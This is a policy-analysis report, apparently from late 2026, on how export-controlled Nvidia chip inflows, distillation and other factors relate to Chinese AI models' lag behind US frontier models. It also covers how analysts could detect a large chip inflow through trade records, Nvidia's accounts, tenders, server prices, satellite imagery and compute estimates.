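China's lag behind the best American models, measured in months, shrank sharply between June and September 2024, about ten months after legal H800 sales ended. The drop is mostly an artefact of measuring in months rather than an effect of the chip inflow. The best American score had barely moved between March 2023 and February 2024, so a Chinese model just below that plateau counted as 15 months behind, and one slightly above it counted as three or four months behind. Alibaba's Qwen models improved by only 3.7 points between June and September. China fell further behind in points, because OpenAI had released its first reasoning models a week before Qwen2.5-72B.

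The gap then widened during 2025, after China imported H20s with the processing power of about 164,000 H200s in 2024. The H20s may still have kept the gap from growing even wider, since they suit inference and could have served customers or generated data for reinforcement learning. Smugglers also brought in about as much processing power that year, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the H20s.

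The gap narrowed in 2026 until K3 came out in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, nearly nine points above K3. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) was warning of a gap of up to nine months.

### Measures that show China closer or further behind

Several widely reported figures suggest that China has almost caught up. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent in October. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had already described the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model leading by 2.7 per cent in March.

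A difference of a few per cent can represent months of work, especially on tests where both countries' models are close to full marks. The size of the gap also depends on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 was only about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to agents and short coding tasks. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

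Private tests are the best check on a model's capability, since developers can't train for them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks it had chosen in advance, two of which were not public. It found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked only two months behind.

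In British government tests of hacking skills, models that anyone can download have somewhat narrowed the gap with the best closed models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months for two Chinese models released in 2026, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

### Barred Blackwell chips in Chinese models

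The best technical evidence that Chinese laboratories use Blackwells comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026. A model's parameters start as random numbers whose pattern depends on the type of chip that generated them, and traces of that pattern survive training. The traces in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group have released since April 2026 match Blackwell chips, while those in earlier models from the same companies match Hopper.

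The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It identifies only the chips that created the starting parameters, but a laboratory would probably use the same type for training. The method can't show where the chips were or how the laboratory got them.

Unemployment Labs estimates that Kimi K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months, and MiniMax-M3 only 500 to 600. Moonshot, K3's developer, may have obtained more since. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes an August contract for 32 servers, worth about $65 million. Moonshot disputes the documents, and the contract came too late to have contributed to K3.

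If Blackwells alone caused a jump, the laboratories that switched to them should have improved faster than those that didn't. Zhipu provides a comparison, because the newest of its models that Unemployment Labs could examine still match Hopper.

| Developer | Models compared | Chips behind the later model | Points gained | Points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 to K3 | Blackwell | 9.1 | 1.6 |
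| DeepSeek | V3.2 to V4-Pro | Blackwell | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 to M3 | Blackwell | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7 to GLM-5.2 | Probably Hopper | 8.1 | 1.4 |

Zhipu improved almost as fast as Moonshot, about twice as fast as MiniMax and more than twice as fast as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's next gain also had little to do with new hardware. Its July version of V4-Flash scored 5.1 points above V4-Pro, a larger model, after 14 more weeks of post-training. Four companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and each pair of models covers only a few months.

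K3 is the best candidate for a jump caused by compute. Its estimated training compute is almost six times the 4.2 × 10^24 operations Epoch AI gives for Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. If effective compute at the frontier grows between 12-fold and 50-fold a year, that increase equals five to eight months of frontier progress. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, this would add 6 to 10 points. K3 scored 11 points higher, so extra compute could explain most of the improvement.

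It is less clear whether K3 also broke the national trend. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* found its preliminary score of 155.5 exactly on the Chinese trend line, but the score later rose to 157.3. That is 3 points above the 154.3 predicted for K3's release date by a straight line from Qwen2.5-72B through Kimi K2.6, a lead equal to about two and a half months of frontier progress. The 90 per cent interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so the true difference could be close to zero.

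### The first H200s

It is too early to judge the effect of the H200s that began reaching ByteDance, Tencent and others in August 2026. Ten thousand H200s are about five times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, and they have the same processor. If a new model takes 6 to 17 months from delivery, as estimated earlier, the first results from August's chips would appear between February 2027 and January 2028. Extra post-training of an existing model might produce a gain by January 2027.

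### Distillation and other explanations

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), McGuire argues that this lets Chinese companies skip a significant part of training, though not all of it, at almost no cost.

The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in July that the company had a "sophisticated internal platform" for doing this and switched access methods to avoid detection. McGuire adds that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This may be a sign of distillation, but a model could also pick up the habit from Claude's answers on public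 websites.

Training on Fable's answers can't explain all of K3's improvement. Anthropic released Fable only 37 days before K3, and K3's main run probably took two to three months. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers near the end of training, most likely in post-training, but it still needed a large cluster to train the underlying model.

K3's uneven abilities fit the accusation. It matched Fable at writing efficient code for GPUs, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for those models. In another test, the American models took full control of the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 never did. The Decoder suggests distillation may be the reason. The public versions of American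 models have safeguards against hacking, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about it. Training K3 heavily for popular benchmarks could also have produced a similar pattern.

Distillation could also keep the gap fairly steady regardless of chip supply. Each new American model gives followers better outputs to train on, but only once it is available. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 finds that Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, well before the first models with Blackwell traces. scaling01 considers distillation, luck and the general ease of catching up as possible explanations.

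Rented compute makes the dates of inflows unreliable. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand, and Unemployment Labs cites a report of about 36,000 Blackwells going into Malaysian data centres for ByteDance. These chips don't have to enter China, so a laboratory's compute can rise while China's chip imports fall.

Published methods also spread quickly, and a study of chip deliveries alone would not capture their effect. After DeepSeek released R1 and explained how it was trained, other Chinese laboratories could build reasoning models without repeating all the research. Six months later, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking scored 5 points higher than R1.

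### Chips without a large research base

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and American approval to buy advanced chips, but far fewer AI researchers than China. Their experience could show how much a country can achieve with advanced chips but without a large research base.

The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-180B in September 2023, after training it on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. The training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than DeepSeek later used for V3. Falcon-180B scored 111.7 on Epoch AI's index, 21 points below V3. Much of that difference reflects 16 months of progress in methods across the industry. But Alibaba's Qwen-14B, released less than three weeks after Falcon-180B with a thirteenth as many parameters, scored 112.6. The institute's Falcon 2 11B, released in May 2024, scored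 109.1, below the 116.3 of Meta's smaller Llama 3-8B, released a month earlier.

The large licences came later, in November 2025, when the US Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 GB300s each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Each allowance has about the same 8-bit computing power as 79,000 H200s, but these are limits on sales, so fewer chips may have been delivered. Epoch AI did not expect OpenAI's Stargate site in the UAE to have any compute until December 2026. American companies will use much of the capacity of Gulf data centres, so counting the chips in a country can overstate how much compute its own laboratories have.

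Epoch AI's scores up to July 2026 include no Saudi models and no Emirati models released after Falcon 2. Gulf laboratories have released other models, including K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and an Abu Dhabi university published in September 2025. They built it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, despite having better access to American chips.

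## How outsiders could detect a sudden inflow

No public count exists of the advanced chips running in China, so outsiders have to estimate the number from trade records, company accounts and other documents kept for different reasons. Most of these appear weeks or months after the chips have moved.

### Customs records

A large inflow should show up first in trade statistics. China, Hong Kong and the United States publish monthly figures by product and trading partner, usually within two months. The product categories combine AI servers with other computers, so a rise in trade value could mean more AI chips, more expensive ones or more ordinary servers.

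Licensed H200s should be easier to detect because they pass through the United States on their way to China. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion. The 25 per cent tariff would raise $3.75 billion to $4.5 billion, and US statistics list duties by product. Hong Kong records re-exports by destination, so its figures could show whether chips later went to the mainland or to a third country.

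Smugglers can hide servers from customs records by declaring them as other goods. Epoch AI could find the $3.2 billion gap between Malaysian and Chinese figures only because China recorded servers that Malaysia didn't. Customs records also miss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's results, published on 17 November, covered sales from 27 July to 25 October, so the sales were three weeks to almost four months old by then. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its direct customer, often a server manufacturer, and Epoch AI notes that installing the chips can then take weeks or months. Nvidia's forecasts are a worse guide, because it had predicted no such revenue from China for that quarter but recorded $2.4 billion.

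The accounts rarely give sales of a single chip, so Epoch AI had to work out H800 sales from China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was 19 per cent while the chip was legal. The accounts also do not show where chips go after a customer outside China buys them. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the smuggling case, recorded $13.3 billion of contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, some of them with an Alibaba subsidiary.

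Market researchers try to count all the chips that reach China, whoever sold them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports 1.65 million AI chips from Chinese makers. The research firm IDC estimates that Nvidia's share had fallen to 34 per cent by the first half of 2026 (cited in Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Said Its China AI Business Was Dead*).

Nvidia had sold China almost nothing under licence in those six months. If other makers shipped 1 million chips, Nvidia's 34 per cent share would be about 515,000. Some may have been old stock or weaker cards that need no licence, but the estimate suggests a sizeable unofficial trade. The fall from 60 per cent is harder to interpret, because growing Chinese output could have caused it even if Nvidia's shipments stayed the same.

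### Nvidia's revenue and the Hong Kong stockpile

Nvidia's accounts don't fit the report of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. In the previous quarter, according to Duprey, they were less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue, which Nvidia (2026) reported as $89.0 billion, so they were below $890 million. Earlier quarters can't add much, since a US official testified in July that exports had been minimal.

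| | Revenue | Chips at $30,000 each | Chips at $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | under $0.89 billion | under 30,000 | under 36,000 |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 80,000 | 96,000 |
| Both quarters | under $3.3 billion | under 110,000 | under 132,000 |
| Needed for 600,000 chips | – | $18 billion | $15 billion |

Nvidia hasn't published the price, but a mainland quote from October 2025 put an eight-chip H200 server at about 2 million yuan, or about $35,000 a chip. That includes the rest of the server and the dealer's profit, so $25,000 to $30,000 for the chip alone is plausible. To sell 600,000 chips for $3.3 billion, Nvidia would have had to charge only $5,500 each. Duprey reports that the sales lowered Nvidia's gross margin, but a discount of about 80 per cent is hard to believe.

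At least 470,000 chips therefore need another explanation. Nvidia may have booked them as sales to server manufacturers or cloud companies outside China. Megaspeed's contracts would pay for 440,000 to 530,000 H200s, which is close to the number of unexplained chips. But nobody has shown a connection, and a contract doesn't prove delivery. Earlier licensed sales were too small to account for the difference.

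The chips could also still belong to Nvidia, which records revenue only when it delivers them to a customer. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, and it had an estimated 950,000 H200s in early 2026. It may have moved some of these to Hong Kong before the buyers took delivery.

The figure of 600,000 could also be wrong. It came from two anonymous people, who may have counted chips that Washington had licensed instead of chips in warehouses. Ten allowances of 75,000, less 10,000 chips already delivered from each, would leave 650,000. This explanation is a guess, but the company's accounts are stronger evidence than an anonymous estimate. Unless trade figures or tariff receipts show otherwise, it is safer to assume that Chinese companies had bought at most about 130,000 licensed H200s, including those already on the mainland.

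### Investment reports and share prospectuses

Alibaba and Tencent publish their capital spending every quarter, while ByteDance, which has no listed shares, doesn't have to. The published totals include buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers, and neither company reports AI chips separately. American companies don't either. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia hardware made up about 30 per cent of capital spending at Microsoft and Meta in 2024, based on analysts' estimates of each customer's share of Nvidia's sales.

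Small deliveries would be impossible to see in spending figures. At $30,000 a chip, 10,000 H200s cost $300 million, or 0.4 per cent of the $70 billion that Goldman Sachs expected China's top internet companies to invest in data centres in 2026. Buying 600,000 would take about a quarter of that sum. Higher spending could also be misleading, because a company that pays three times as much for each chip can triple its budget without getting more chips.

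Prospectuses, which companies publish when they sell shares, can be much more precise. The American cloud company CoreWeave disclosed in March 2025 that it had ended 2024 with 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity, up from 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts a year earlier. The 197,000 new chips therefore used 290 megawatts, or about 1.47 kilowatts each, which fits H100s and H200s.

According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, prospectuses from Chinese chip designers should reveal more about their shipments. These could confirm that domestic supply is growing, but probably several months after the growth begins.

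### Public tenders

Chinese public bodies announce what they plan to buy and later name the supplier. The first notice can appear before any chips arrive, so it is one of the few early signals of an inflow. Duprey reports that Reuters found more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents for projects using restricted Nvidia chips, worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion). The buyers included regional cloud data centres, state-owned engineering groups and universities, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026).

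If buyers spent the whole sum on H200 servers, they would get about 31,000 chips at the October 2026 mainland price, or 92,000 at the price a year earlier. The real number is probably lower because the total includes supporting infrastructure and some projects that are only planned.

A tender notice doesn't prove that anyone received a chip. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) describes a purchase in October. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) describes what is apparently the same purchase, in which the university named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. The notice didn't confirm delivery or show where the cards came from.

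Searches of public tenders also miss some purchases. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) found that buyers often hide restricted chips inside large orders for many products. The 56 chips it found cost only $1.7 million. Internet companies don't have to publish tenders, so these searches leave out the buyers most likely to train a frontier model.

### The tripled server price

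Dealers' prices can change within days of a sudden inflow. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times as much as a year earlier. The simplest explanation is that chips were still scarce, since an inflow large enough to meet demand should have pushed the price down. Buyers also can't have expected Beijing to release a large stockpile soon, or many would have waited.

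The evidence for the price is thin. One person reported it to Reuters, and EconoTimes points out that it was a quoted price, which doesn't confirm a sale. The university's cards cost 42 per cent less per chip than the server, although the server price includes other components. The cards still cost about $61,000 each, roughly twice Nvidia's likely price.

The shortage affected Blackwell chips as well as the H200. AsiaOne reports that Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan, or about $350,000 a chip if each server held eight. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave paid $30,000 to $40,000 or more per chip in 2025.

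Higher memory prices explain part of the rise. An H200 has six stacks of HBM3E memory, and a Shenzhen broker said each stack cost roughly $3,500 more than a year earlier. If sellers passed on the whole increase, it would add about $21,000 to the price of each chip, less than a third of the $70,000 per-chip rise in the server price.

Chinese companies may also have expected to lose access to rented chips. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Dealers may also have charged more because of recent smuggling prosecutions.

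Rising demand makes the price harder to interpret. If the price triples while the number of chips sold rises by half, buyers are spending 4.5 times as much. Spending could grow that much in a market where three companies had just ordered more than three million workstation cards. The price is good evidence against an inflow large enough to end the shortage, but a smaller inflow could have occurred while prices were rising.

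### Satellite images

Satellite images can reveal a new data centre a year or more before it opens. Analysts estimate its power from the cooling equipment, then use that to estimate how many chips it can hold. According to Epoch AI, an H200 uses 1,472 watts and a B300 uses 2,258, including each chip's share of the server and network. A site that supplies 100 megawatts to its computers could hold about 68,000 H200s or 44,000 B300s. Those B300s would do 8-bit arithmetic about as fast as 100,000 H200s, so an analyst who guesses the wrong chip will still make a large error in estimating the site's computing capacity, even with a perfect measurement of its power.

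Outsiders cannot see chips stored in a warehouse, and chips that fill empty racks may not change the outside of a building. Ten thousand H200s need about 17.5 megawatts including cooling, while Huawei's campus at Horinger already used 170 megawatts excluding cooling. Epoch AI warns that counts based on working data centres usually lag behind the number of chips a company owns.

Infrared images can show the heat from an undeclared data centre, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). But observers can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power use alone, and no published study measures how often the method raises false alarms. Small training runs are especially hard to find. Training BLOOM, an earlier language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, less than 1 per cent of what 10,000 H200s would use.

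### Estimating compute from a released model

A new model may appear 6 to 17 months after a large delivery. If the developer publishes its parameters and training data, anyone can estimate the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For DeepSeek-V3, this gives

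6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek also published its chip-hours, which provide a check. At their peak 16-bit speed, the H800s could have done 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time, so the run used about 35 per cent of their capacity, which is normal for training. But the formula can't show how many chips a developer owns, because 7,000 H200s working for 100 days do about as much as 23,000 working for 30.

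Compute estimates are unreliable when developers keep training details secret. The estimate for Kimi K3 assumes 35 trillion training tokens, and if Moonshot used 70 trillion, the true compute was twice the estimate. Many developers publish neither their token counts nor their compute. Ansari notes that even the European Union's rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations rely on what developers report.

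The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning. If a laboratory generates 10 trillion tokens for this purpose with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, at two operations per parameter per token, it adds 22 per cent to the training compute. But chips may reach only 10 per cent of their peak speed when generating text. At that speed, the work would take almost 80 per cent as many chip-hours as the main training run.

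When a developer keeps a model's size secret, analysts can estimate its compute from benchmark scores. This method fails for distilled models, which can score highly with much less compute, so an analyst may credit the developer with chips it never had. If the parameters are available to download, analysts can at least identify the type of chip from traces of the kind that Unemployment Labs found.

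### Trackers of China's total compute

ChinaTalk added up every known source of chips and estimated that China had access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. The count leaves out the licensed H200s.

| Source | Central estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
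| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. That is probably too wide, because all four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 million to 4 million. Even with that narrower range, an inflow of 600,000 H200s could go undetected.

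Separate estimates for each source are more useful. Another 600,000 legally imported chips would more than double the estimate in the first row, but the same number of smuggled chips would fit within the existing uncertainty. Trackers' estimates can also rise when no new chips have arrived. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of news of the Supermicro case, although the chips in that case had moved months earlier.

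ChinaTalk's second article instead estimated how much compute China needs to train and run its models, and also reached about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck. The largest item in the inference estimate, business use, is a guess of 40 per cent of the American level. In principle, comparing the two methods could reveal a stockpile, since idle chips add to supply without adding to use, but the errors are far too large for that now.

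An official Chinese figure provides another check. A reader pointed ChinaTalk to a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10^21 operations per second at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if 8-bit. ChinaTalk's total, excluding rented chips, is 1.8 million.

Epoch AI's estimates of China's compute leave out rented compute. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has officially sold China the equivalent of 400,000 H100s since 2022, less than its central estimate for smuggling. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of compute. This ranking compares chips by peak speed, so it may overstate how much useful work Huawei's chips do.

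### Telling an inflow from a stockpile

Outsiders can be confident that new chips are running in China only if several signals change together. The table shows what to expect if a large shipment of H200s reaches Hong Kong.

| Signal | Chips enter use on the mainland | Chips stay in storage | Chips go to a third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong trade records | Re-exports to the mainland rise | Imports rise but re-exports don't | Re-exports elsewhere rise |
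| Mainland chip prices | Fall | Stay high | Stay high |
| Chinese data centres | Use more power | No change | No change |
| Chinese AI services | Fewer usage limits within months | No change | Could improve if Chinese companies rent the chips |

The table omits Nvidia's revenue because it could rise in all three cases. The most useful early sign is a rise in re-exports to the mainland followed by a lasting fall in prices. If companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek then relaxed their usage limits, the chips would almost certainly be in use. A larger model months later would show that some of them had been used for training.

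The RTX Pro 5500 could cause a false alarm in early 2027. If Nvidia fills 10 per cent of the orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, the cards will be worth about $3.5 billion, as much as about 117,000 H200s at $30,000 each. Trade figures would rise sharply, and server prices might fall as companies moved inference to the new cards. To distinguish these cards from H200s, an analyst would need the number of units as well as their total value, since the cards are much cheaper.
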